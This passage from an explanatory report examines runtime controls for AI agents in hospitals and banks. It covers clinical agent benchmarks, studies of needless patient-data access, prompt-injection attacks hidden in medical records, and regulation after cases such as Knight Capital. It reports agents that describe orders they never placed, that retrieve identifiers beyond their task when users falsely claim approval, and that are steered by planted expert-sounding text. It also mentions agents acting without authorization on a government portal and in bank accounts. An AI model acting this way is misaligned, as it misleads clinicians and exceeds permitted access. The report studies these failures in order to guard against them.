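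GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% in all three of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7% and 18%. The best open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, managed 18.7% and 6%. If GPT-5.5 had the same independent chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 10% of them. It did so on 28%, so it probably does some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. A hospital could give an agent only the reliable tasks, provided it can identify them in advance.

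A failed task doesn't necessarily endanger a patient. About half of the failed steps involved clinical reasoning, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often they left out a detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When they failed to carry out an action, it was usually because they described the right order in a note but never created it in the system. This could be dangerous because a doctor who reads the note may believe the order exists.

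Tests can also miss unsafe behavior. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct runs from an older test, MedAgentBench, and inserted one error into each copy, such as the wrong patient or a tenfold change in dose. In 38 copies, the error was a missing lab check that should precede an order, and MedAgentBench's own grader passed all 38. Half of the wrong-patient errors left the agent's final answer unchanged, much as the draft in the invented case doesn't show that the result belongs to someone else.

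### Needless access to patient data

An agent can also open the right patient's record and retrieve more than the task needs. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) planted invented identifiers in 100 synthetic patient records and ran 374,000 trials with five models. Some tasks required a patient's identity, while others needed only clinical information. The researchers recorded whether the agent called a tool that returned identifiers and whether those identifiers then appeared in its answer.

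With the weakest privacy instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus called the tool needlessly in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials. The strictest instructions reduced this to between 1.3% and 6.7%. But users could often get around the instructions by claiming, without evidence, that someone had approved the access. Across the three stricter levels, that claim led to needless calls in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a plain request.

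Claude Opus 4.8 never made an unnecessary call. GPT-5.5 made them in 20.9% of trials at the weakest level and 0.51% at the next, although the paper's abstract reports none for this model. The researchers tested these two models with fewer variations in wording, so the comparison between models is only rough.

A reviewer who read only the agents' answers would have missed much of this access. Under the strictest instructions, between 48% and 93% of the three weaker models' needless calls left no planted identifier in the answer, but all of them would appear in a log of tool calls. The needless access also had no clear benefit, since answers were about as complete without it.

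The researchers then tested a check that ran before the tool, using 1,356 needless and 3,832 necessary calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest instructions. As the checker, Claude Opus 4.8 refused every needless call and 22 (0.574%) of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, but it used the researchers' own labels for which tasks needed identifiers. The model checkers also received the criterion behind those labels. A hospital should expect more errors where the need for a patient's identity is open to interpretation.

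### Injected text in medical records

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested instructions hidden in documents, whereas the privacy trials tested pressure from users. They added one misleading passage to each of 591 medical exam questions. They compared single models with teams of agents that discuss a case before deciding, and counted how often a correct answer changed to the one the attacker wanted.

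| System | Model | Attack success without a defense | With the best existing defense | With the researchers' defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents (team) | Qwen3.8-27B | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents (team) | Qwen3.8-27B | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model | Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents (team) | Llama-3.3-70B | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

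Discussion among the agents gave little protection because they had all read the same planted text. Existing defenses worked well against passages that gave the model orders but less well against those that resembled a doctor's opinion. In one example, a note citing expert consensus led a team of agents to recommend reassurance instead of preventive medicine for a newborn exposed to HIV. Even with the best existing defense against them, notes of this kind succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

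When the researchers asked a deceived model to check the planted passage against the patient's symptoms and test results, it rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time. Their defense uses this ability by separating findings from opinions, removing opinions that the findings don't support, and having the system decide again. The defense was less effective on free-text recommendations, where it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 26.5–33.3% to 12.4–19.9%. It also relies on the findings being true. In the invented potassium case, the agent would be checking a reasonable recommendation against another patient's genuine result.

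Prompt injections can succeed much more often in other settings. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports that injections succeeded in 94.4% of trials across 216 simulated conversations with patients. The most dangerous scenarios included drugs such as thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects.

Both studies tested medical answers and advice, not orders in a record system. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) is closer to that setting because it attacked agents as they carried out clinical workflows. It found that newer models did the clinical work better but were largely no more secure, so a hospital can't count on the next model to fix the security problem. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) reasonably recommends putting safety controls in the software that coordinates the agents, rather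 than relying on a model to recognize planted text.

### Demonstrated and expected harm

These experiments show that agents make dangerous mistakes under test conditions. It is not yet known whether, or how often, those mistakes reach patients. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old data and small expert evaluations. With so few trials in everyday care, nobody can reliably estimate the rate of injury or the benefits that might outweigh it.

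There is reason to expect some harm, because hospitals are connecting agents to more systems, and the errors in these tests, such as missing orders and wrong doses, can hurt people when humans make them. But most of the simulations leave out the nurses and pharmacists who may catch a bad order before it reaches the patient.

Evidence of actual privacy harm is also limited. The OpenAI agent that opened non-public files on an Australian government portal did not belong to a health organization.

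Estimates of how much harm controls would prevent are even weaker. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, report that their governance framework reduced incidents in simulated hospitals by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. They assumed the probabilities of incidents and detection, so the reduction depends on those assumptions and can't be used to predict results in a real hospital.

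### What HIPAA requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of medical records. Its Security Rule applies to most health providers and insurers, and to contractors that handle electronic patient data for them. Prakash and colleagues point out that the law prescribes no controls specifically for agents, but its general requirements apply to systems where agents read or change patient data.

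| Requirement | What the organization must do | What it means for an agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limit access to people and software with approved rights, and give each user a unique identity | The agent needs approved rights, and its actions should be traceable | Whether each call is necessary |
| Audit controls | Record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data | The organization has to be able to review what the agent did | Which details to record, and how quickly to review them |
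| Integrity | Protect data from improper alteration or destruction | The organization has to guard against an agent wrongly changing or deleting records | Which changes need a person's approval |

An organization could meet all three requirements and still have the accident described in the hypothetical case. The agent had permission to use the lab tool, the log recorded the call, and nobody altered a record improperly. A per-call check would have prevented the accident, but the Security Rule doesn't explicitly require one.

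HIPAA also has a "minimum necessary" standard, which generally limits organizations to using or disclosing only the patient data needed for a given purpose. Lee, Banerjee and Lee note that the standard exempts treatment and that organizations apply it by job role, not by reviewing each request. So the needless calls in their trials are not automatically violations. The researchers present their test as a stricter rule that a hospital could choose to impose on its agents.

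In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services published a proposal for a stricter Security Rule. It would require encryption and multi-factor login, with limited exceptions, and an inventory of the technology that handles patient data. The inventory would help a hospital that has lost track of its agents, but encryption and stronger logins would do little to stop an agent from misusing valid access. The proposal has no legal force unless the department adopts a final rule.

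### When an agent counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but Congress exempted several kinds of software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Purely administrative software, such as a scheduling agent, is exempt. Software that supports a clinician's decisions is also exempt if it meets four conditions:

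- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The last condition makes the approval screen legally important. An agent that drafts a potassium order and shows the patient's result beside it has a reasonable claim to the exemption. An agent that places the order itself, or gives no reasons, would have trouble meeting the condition. The same product could therefore be exempt in one configuration and a regulated device in another.

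In the European Union, the AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Makers of high-risk systems will have to provide for logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, though these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Khan and colleagues object that the Act classifies risks but doesn't enforce anything while an agent is running. They are right in that no law can block a tool call, but the duty to provide for human oversight could still push makers to build controls that do.

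### The burden on clinicians

Doctors have a good argument against requiring approval for everything an agent does. Liu and colleagues note that work in electronic records already dominates clinicians' days and contributes to burnout, which is one reason hospitals want agents. If a doctor has to check each of the 27 tool calls in a typical PhysicianBench task, the agent may save no time.

Frequent false alarms would make this worse. Ghafouri had six open models judge whether agents' clinical actions were safe. The judges flagged 56% of correct runs when they were given only the final answer and asked for an overall verdict, but only 6% to 8% when they could also see the agent's tool calls and the record system's responses. Suppose an agent prepares 500 correct orders a day and each alarm takes two minutes to review. Judges that saw only the answers would create more than nine hours of unnecessary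 work a day, compared with about 70 minutes at a 7% rate.

Together, these judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full record caught 97% of the inserted errors. This is promising, but Ghafouri had used the same kind of checker to select the correct runs, so the test couldn't measure how often it raises false alarms. No clinicians had reviewed her ratings of potential harm.

Controls can also hurt patients by blocking or delaying the right action. Under one set of privacy instructions in the needless-access trials, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to make 15.4% of the identity lookups its tasks required. Omitting a magnesium replacement when a patient's level is dangerously low has the highest harm rating on Ghafouri's scale, and a control that blocks the order leaves the patient in the same danger. HIPAA's Security Rule addresses part of this problem by requiring a procedure for getting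 patient data in an emergency.

Asking for more approvals may not produce careful review. In the first week after a software upgrade, staff at Providence, a 51-hospital system, accepted 84% of AI-generated drafts and 91.8% of suggestions for prescription prior authorization, according to *Providence’s AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade* (Becker's Hospital Review). The drafts may have been good, or busy staff may have accepted them without much thought. To find out which, a hospital could insert known errors into drafts in a test system and count how many its staff catch.

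Hospitals can reduce the burden by using software for checks that need no medical judgment. A program can confirm that a lab result and an order belong to the same patient without interrupting anyone. Doctors would then review fewer, more important decisions, such as whether the patient should receive potassium. Someone still has to build and maintain those checks. Epic's Phil Lindemann told TechTarget that the company expects to spend more time auditing, tracking and evaluating its AI than building it.

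## Why does this matter in finance?

An AI agent with authority to act can send money or place trades faster than anyone can check them, and the bank may not get the money back. In most of the uses that financial firms describe publicly, a person still makes the final decision, but US supervisors are preparing for agents that make payments and lending decisions. Existing financial laws apply to these agents even when the laws don't mention AI, but few specify where a control has to act. The main US guidance on testing models does not cover agents.

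### Assistance and authority to act

US banks have moved from virtual assistants to more complex uses such as regulatory monitoring and credit underwriting, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The risk depends mainly on whether the software advises an employee or acts itself:

| Area | Assistance | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Summarizes an application for a loan officer | Approves or refuses the loan |
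| Payments | Flags a suspicious transfer | Sends a transfer, or releases one that the bank has held |
| Trading | Drafts a research note | Sends an order to an exchange |
| Insurance | Compares a claim with the policy | Pays the claim |

Summarizing documents was US brokers' most common use of generative AI, according to the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the industry body that regulates them. In Australia, the insurer Allianz uses a team of AI agents to process small claims for food spoiled in power cuts, but an employee makes the final decision on each payout.

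Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds among the uses likely to get closer attention from bank examiners. A fraud hold is a temporary block on a suspicious payment, so an agent that releases one can cause a loss without starting a payment. There is no public count of how many banks have given agents these powers.

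Customers also use their own agents. US lawmakers have expressed alarm about reports of outside agents taking unauthorized actions in people's bank accounts, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. A bank's controls on its own agents don't prevent this, because the bank may see only a valid login.

None of these accounts names the agent's framework, so it is unclear whether any of the agents runs on LangChain or AutoGPT. GitHub Copilot has no authority to trade when it edits a bank's trading software, but the code it writes may have that authority once someone installs it.

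### Speed, divided duties and records

Finance has always had errors and fraud, but three features of the business make an uncontrolled agent especially risky.

Transactions are fast and often hard to reverse. A cardholder can dispute a purchase, but instant bank payments and cryptocurrency transfers are usually final. After a redirected payout like the one in Mellafe Zuvic's test, the thief could move the money elsewhere before the merchant noticed. A firm can reverse a mistaken stock purchase only by selling the shares at whatever price the market then offers.

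Banks also divide duties between people. One employee prepares a large payment and a second approves it, so that neither can steal the money or make a costly mistake alone. If a bank gives one agent both employees' permissions, the log may still show two steps, but the second is no longer an independent check. Using two agents may not restore that independence, because both may read the same planted email, as the teams of medical agents did. The second person also has to approve the specific transfer before the money leaves, which MI9's timed approval rule didn't ensure.

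Finally, financial firms must be able to reconstruct their decisions. US lenders, for example, must give a refused applicant the main reasons or explain how to get them. If an agent refused the loan, the lender needs to know which records it read, which rules applied and what score it received. According to Joshi and colleagues, in practice no team can establish who authorized the decision, because the product team owns the model, engineers own the systems it runs on, and compliance staff own the policy.

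### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital suffered one of the best-documented failures of automated trading. Its software followed fixed rules and did not use a language model, but the case is relevant here because nothing stopped the software when those rules produced absurd results.

AP traces the failure to two mistakes, one in 2005 and one in July 2012. Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains the software involved. It happened like this:

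1. Knight's order router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the market. One part of its code counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was full.
2. In 2005 Knight moved that counting step to another part of the software. It didn't retest the old code that had relied on it.
3. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one. No second technician checked.
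4. On August 1 the missed server received customers' orders and ran the old code. It could no longer tell when an order was full, so it kept sending more child orders.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), Knight Capital's order router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. It averaged nearly 1,500 orders a second, too many for a person to approve one by one. Knight traded 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million.

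Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't act on them.

Knight Capital's other safeguards also depended on people. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a monitoring tool that displayed the firm's positions but raised no automatic alarm. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Staff had no quick and reliable way to stop the router, and while trying to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

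A modern coding agent could contribute to a similar loss even if its code were perfect. If the Copilot cloud agent had written Knight's new code and a programmer had carefully reviewed the pull request, the technician could still have failed to copy the code to the eighth server. Code review therefore doesn't replace limits on what the installed program can do.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

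Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The case was the first the SEC brought under the rule, which it adopted in 2010. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* quotes the SEC as saying that brokers with access to a market must have controls "reasonably designed to limit the risks". Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule* adds that the rule aims to protect other traders and the market as well as the broker.

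These controls must work before an order enters the market:

| Required control | What it should block | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and capital limits | Orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total | Losses below the total |
| Price and size checks | Orders outside set limits, singly or over a short period, and apparent duplicates | A mistaken order of ordinary size and price |
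| Regulatory checks | Orders that break a rule the broker must meet before trading, or that involve a security the customer may not trade | A lawful order that the customer doesn't want |
| Access limits | Use of the trading system by anyone the broker hasn't approved | Misuse by an approved person or program |

The broker must also keep these controls under its direct control, send trade reports to its surveillance staff immediately, and review the system regularly. Its chief executive must certify compliance every year.

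The limit on totals matters most in a case like Knight's. A check on each child order might have found nothing unusual, because the harm came from the number of orders. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have revealed the problem almost at once.

An exchange order from a language model would have to pass the same checks, because the rule applies to the order regardless of what produced it. But the rule covers only brokers' access to securities markets, so it doesn't require equivalent checks on a bank's payment agent or an insurer's claims agent. Knight's loss also shows that a legal duty to have controls doesn't prevent losses unless the firm builds controls that work.

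### SAGE-Fin's separation of proposals from authority

An order can pass every market access check even if the agent based it on an outdated price or misunderstood a customer. In *Context Is Not Authority*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a control called SAGE-Fin for such cases. They argue that correct information doesn't by itself give an agent permission to act on it. For example, a fee quote can be accurate when the agent looks it up but wrong by the time the customer receives it.

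SAGE-Fin treats everything a model produces as a proposal. Suppose a trading agent notices that a stock is rising and proposes a small purchase:

1. A fixed program, called a compiler, turns the proposal into a structured record. It contains the type of action, the stock, the authority requested and the evidence required. SAGE-Fin rejects any proposal that the compiler can't convert.
2. SAGE-Fin looks for the required evidence, such as a current price, the customer's authorization and an estimate of slippage, which is the difference between the expected price and the one actually paid. It lists anything missing or out of date as "coverage debt".
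3. A controller sets the most that the agent may do.
4. If that includes a real trade, SAGE-Fin issues a digital receipt for this exact order, account and period.
5. Just before the order leaves, SAGE-Fin rebuilds the record and checks the receipt against current conditions. If the price or a risk limit has changed too much, the order stops.
6. Afterwards, SAGE-Fin compares the trade with what it authorized. A serious mismatch reduces what the agent may do next.

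For trades, the controller in step 3 chooses from five levels. From lowest to highest, they are blocked, diagnostic, educational, paper trade (a simulation) and small live trade. In simplified form, the rule is:

authority = min(base, evidence, state, market conditions)

Each term is the highest level that one kind of check allows. If the action type, the account's state and market conditions all allow a small live trade, but the slippage estimate is missing, the evidence term may allow only a paper trade, and the result is then a paper trade. A very strong price signal can't make up for the missing estimate, though it might if the software averaged the scores.

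The receipts also separate different kinds of permission. A trading system may reserve money for an order before the final checks. In SAGE-Fin, the receipt for that reservation can't be used to send the order, and a receipt for a message to a customer can't authorize a trade. This would help a bank separate preparing a transaction from approving it, provided different people or programs control the two steps.

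Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests show the software follows its specification, not that the specification makes agents safe. They wrote 616 cases and ran five sets of fixed rules on them, which produced 3,080 outputs. Their prototype gave the same allow-or-block answer as their reference version in all 616 cases, which is unsurprising because the same team wrote the rules, the software and the cases. They also ran 22 tests of selected parts.

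SAGE-Fin has also handled real customer messages at an unnamed cryptocurrency platform. A separate team there reviewed it and found it very useful, but Tang and colleagues could disclose only that general conclusion. The review can't show how many harmful messages SAGE-Fin prevented without an error rate or a comparison group. It also covered only replies to customers, so it provides no evidence about live trades. The platform's old system had missed three earlier failures, which help explain why the team wanted a new control but don't test SAGE-Fin itself.

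SAGE-Fin's prototype doesn't ensure that each receipt works only once, so a program might reuse a valid receipt to send the same order again. Knight's losses show how expensive repeated orders can be. The changed account balance might cause the second attempt to fail, but a firm shouldn't rely on that. Idempotency keys, which ScopeGate requires for payments, could prevent this reuse. SAGE-Fin also can't control an agent that has another route to the exchange.

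### Why periodic validation suits agents poorly

Banks have long used model risk management to oversee software that makes predictions, such as a model that estimates which borrowers will default. It covers how a bank builds, tests, uses and monitors its quantitative models. During validation, qualified reviewers who are independent enough to object assess whether a model works as expected. They examine its assumptions and data, then compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank may need to adjust or replace it.

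The 2011 US guidance led banks to manage model risk in periodic cycles, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. That works reasonably well for a credit model that stays the same between reviews, but an agent may change. Suppose a bank validates a lending agent in January, when it only drafts recommendations. In March the vendor updates the language model, in April an employee rewrites the prompt, and in May a developer adds a tool that approves loans. By the next January, the agent has been approving loans for eight months, and nobody has validated its ability to do so.

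*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, similarly argues that validating a system once may not be enough when it can answer the same question differently or when a vendor can change it. New permissions can also make an agent much riskier even if the model stays the same. A bank can partly address this by repeating validation whenever the model, prompt or tools change.

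More frequent validation wouldn't replace a check on each action. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and gets 99.9% of them right, ten are wrong every day. That accuracy might be excellent for a forecasting model, but the bank has to stop or recover those ten payments.

### What footnote 3 excludes

On April 17, 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, now use SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Its third footnote describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and "not within the scope of this guidance".

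The exclusion covers only those two kinds of AI, so the guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and to other AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications. If an agent requests that score and decides what to do with it, the guidance covers the score but not the agent's decision. The guidance also excludes fixed, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. That probably excludes a simple list of approved payout accounts, and perhaps Knight's router.

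Joshi and colleagues reasonably read the footnote as leaving each bank responsible for governing its agents. The footnote says that banks' existing risk management "should guide" their choice of controls for any system outside the guidance, but it doesn't name those controls.

The exclusion also changed less than it might seem, because the guidance isn't binding. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that examiners won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

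### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed part of the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners. The framework refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order from October. According to the OCC (2026), a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure increase. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Knight's router fits the description of the rule-based agent.

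Examiners can sort each use of AI into one of four tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4 covers uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers agents with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The tiers depend partly on whether an action can be reversed, so they are a better guide to financial risk than MI9's index.

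The framework also encourages examiners to ask whether human oversight works in practice. Steptoe notes that a reviewer needs enough information, authority and time to intervene. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider how they would suspend an agent, reconstruct what it did and reverse the harm. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

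Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were asking banks what limits they place on agents, who approves agents' actions and how staff can shut the agents down. According to Reuters' unnamed sources, the regulators were still gathering information and hadn't told banks what to do.

### Binding rules and advice in four jurisdictions

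Regulators elsewhere also rely mostly on rules that they wrote for any technology. The table separates those rules from advice about AI.

| Regulator or law | What binds firms | What advises them |
|---|---|---|
| US bank regulators | Banking and consumer protection laws | SR 26-2, which excludes agents, and the OCC's examiner framework |
| FINRA (US brokers) | Rules on supervision, customer communications and records | A 2024 notice on generative AI, and a December 2025 report that covers agents |
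| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Technology risk requirements, including prompt reporting of serious incidents | Guidelines on AI risk, which MAS proposed in November 2025 and which cover agents |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for customers, and rules that hold named senior managers accountable | Its published approach to AI, which relies on existing rules |
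| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Duties to manage technology risk, report major incidents, test systems and oversee suppliers | Supervisors' guidance on applying those duties to AI |

FINRA comes closest to describing runtime controls. Its 2025 report warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and suggests that firms consider tracking agents' actions and restricting what they can do. These are suggestions, but a broker that ignored them could still break FINRA's binding rule on supervision if an agent harmed customers.

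MAS proposed more detailed expectations for managing AI throughout its use. The guidelines don't carry penalties of their own, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when judging the firm's overall risk. The FCA has taken a lighter approach and has said it doesn't plan separate rules for AI.

DORA has the broadest binding technology requirements in this group. It has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies in the EU since January 17, 2025. A firm must submit its first report on a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. These deadlines don't help while an agent's mistake goes unnoticed. DORA also requires firms to detect unusual activity, but it doesn't specifically require a check on each of an agent's tool calls.

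The way a firm obtains its agent affects how DORA applies. When a bank pays for a hosted agent service, DORA requires certain terms in its contract with the supplier. A bank that instead runs LangChain's free library on its own computers has no such contract, so it has to manage the library's risks as part of its own software.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use their existing tools to check that banks' AI operates safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of issuing rules. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* similarly describes the OCC's approach as supervising what a system does rather than the technology behind it.

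There are good reasons for this view. An unauthorized payment costs a customer the same amount whether an agent, an employee or a faulty program sent it. Rules about a particular technology can also become outdated quickly. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that footnote 3 reflects this problem and that banks' existing duties still apply.

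Another American Banker article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers have to work out many of the questions about agents for themselves. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee similarly criticized regulators' "wait and see" approach and urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. Joshi and colleagues point to the same difficulty in technical standards, which may require a company to prevent unauthorized actions without explaining how its software should do so.

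Existing rules are probably enough to hold a bank accountable for its agents, but they give less guidance on which controls to build. A rule can still be specific without mentioning AI. The market access rule, for example, requires brokers to run specified checks before an order reaches the market, whether the order comes from a person, a 2012 order router or a language model.

Regulators could write a similar rule for payments. It might require a limit on total transfers and a check on any new payee before the money leaves, whether a person or software prepared the payment. It would delay some legitimate payments, and there is no good data yet on how many losses from agents it would prevent.

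## How common is the problem, and who is responsible for fixing it?

Surveys suggest that many companies adopt AI before they finish writing policies for it, but none of the widely quoted figures measures how many agents run without runtime controls. Licenses, product terms and laws leave much of the responsibility with the deployer. Framework makers and tool providers could fix some problems more easily, because one change to a default or an API reaches all their customers.

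### Microsoft's three figures

Microsoft reported in February 2026 that over 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents, 47% of organizations have security controls for generative AI, and 29% of employees have used agents their employers hadn't approved. These figures now often appear together, but they don't all come from the same companies.

The 80% comes from usage records. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* counts agents that customers built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, which require little or no programming and are separate from GitHub Copilot. An agent counted as active if it was in production and either someone used it or it ran on its own at least once in the last 28 days of November 2025. A company with 100,000 employees would therefore count if a single employee asked one of these agents a question. The figure is good evidence that agents are widespread, but it doesn't show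 what limits them.

Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026) reports that 47% of 1,725 surveyed data security leaders, all at organizations with at least 500 employees, were putting specific generative AI controls in place, up from 39% a year earlier. The most common priority was to stop employees from uploading sensitive data, followed by staff training. A company that blocks uploads to chatbots could therefore truthfully report having such controls even if nothing checks the refunds its own AI agents issue.

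The 29% is harder to interpret. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) attributes it to a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, but the published survey report contains neither the figure nor the question. Without the question, readers can't tell whether the professionals described their own behavior or estimated what their colleagues do.

TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* (2026) combines figures for two different groups when it states that 80% of Fortune 500 firms deploy agents while "only 47%" have formal security controls. The 47% describes a separate group of organizations in ten countries, so it doesn't show that about half of the Fortune 500 lack controls.

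### McKinsey's adoption and governance figures

Large companies account for most of the recent growth in agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. At companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey also asked which AI risks companies were working to reduce, including unauthorized or unintended actions, but respondents who selected that risk could have meant anything from a training course to a check on every tool call.

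McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring controls. It surveyed about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026 and scored them on a four-level scale. Only about 30% reached level 3 or higher in "agentic AI governance and controls". The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment, so many were rating their own work. The score also combines governance with controls, so an organization at level 2 might have good checks on its agents' actions or none at all.

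Two other McKinsey figures need more caution. Help Net Security says McKinsey found that 80% of organizations had adopted AI and 10% had AI governance, but doesn't name the report. Neither number matches the 2026 surveys, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use and about 30% of organizations reached level 3 for governance.

McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security* claims that 80% of organizations have encountered risky behavior from AI agents, such as exposing data or entering systems without authorization. A McKinsey podcast attributes the figure to "our research", but the article doesn't describe the sample or the question asked. In the trust survey, only about 8% of organizations reported AI-related incidents. Despite the tenfold gap, both figures could be true if "risky behavior" is defined broadly enough to include minor errors.

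### IBM's survey of breached organizations

IBM's 2026 report covers 602 organizations, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) breaks down the report's most quoted figure, that 68% lacked AI governance, into 35% that had no policy and 33% that were still writing one. In the previous year's sample, those shares were 41% and 22%. The share of organizations that had at least started on a policy therefore rose, although the share that had finished one fell.

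IBM also asked about access controls, which are closer to what can stop an agent. Only 40% of the organizations applied them to AI models and data. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. These breached organizations made up only about a fifth of the sample, or roughly 126 organizations. The year before, the figure was 97% of an even smaller group, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

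If the 40% and the 92% measure the same controls, nearly half of the organizations without an AI-related breach had those controls, compared with 8% of the organizations that had a breach. This suggests that access controls help, but people who have just investigated a breach may also judge their controls more harshly. IBM's method can't separate these explanations.

The Ponemon Institute, which did the research, chose the sample by judgment and thinks it favors organizations with mature security programs. Emerging Europe rightly warns against treating the 68% as an estimate for all companies. "Access controls" here include role-based access and multi-factor login. These limit who can reach an AI system, but an agent that passes both can still send a refund to the wrong person.

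### Policies are not controls

A governance program sets out who owns an agent, what it is for and who reviews it, while a runtime control stops a particular action. Suppose a shop has a written AI policy, a committee that meets monthly and a support agent that can refund any amount. A smaller shop has no policy, but its payment service rejects refunds above the original price. A survey would count only the first shop as governed, although the second shop's agent can do less damage.

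Companies need both policies and runtime controls, because someone has to set a rule, such as a refund limit, before software can enforce it. But Bain observes that most organizations' controls for generative AI are "documents and meetings", which don't scale to hundreds of agents that each act thousands of times a day.

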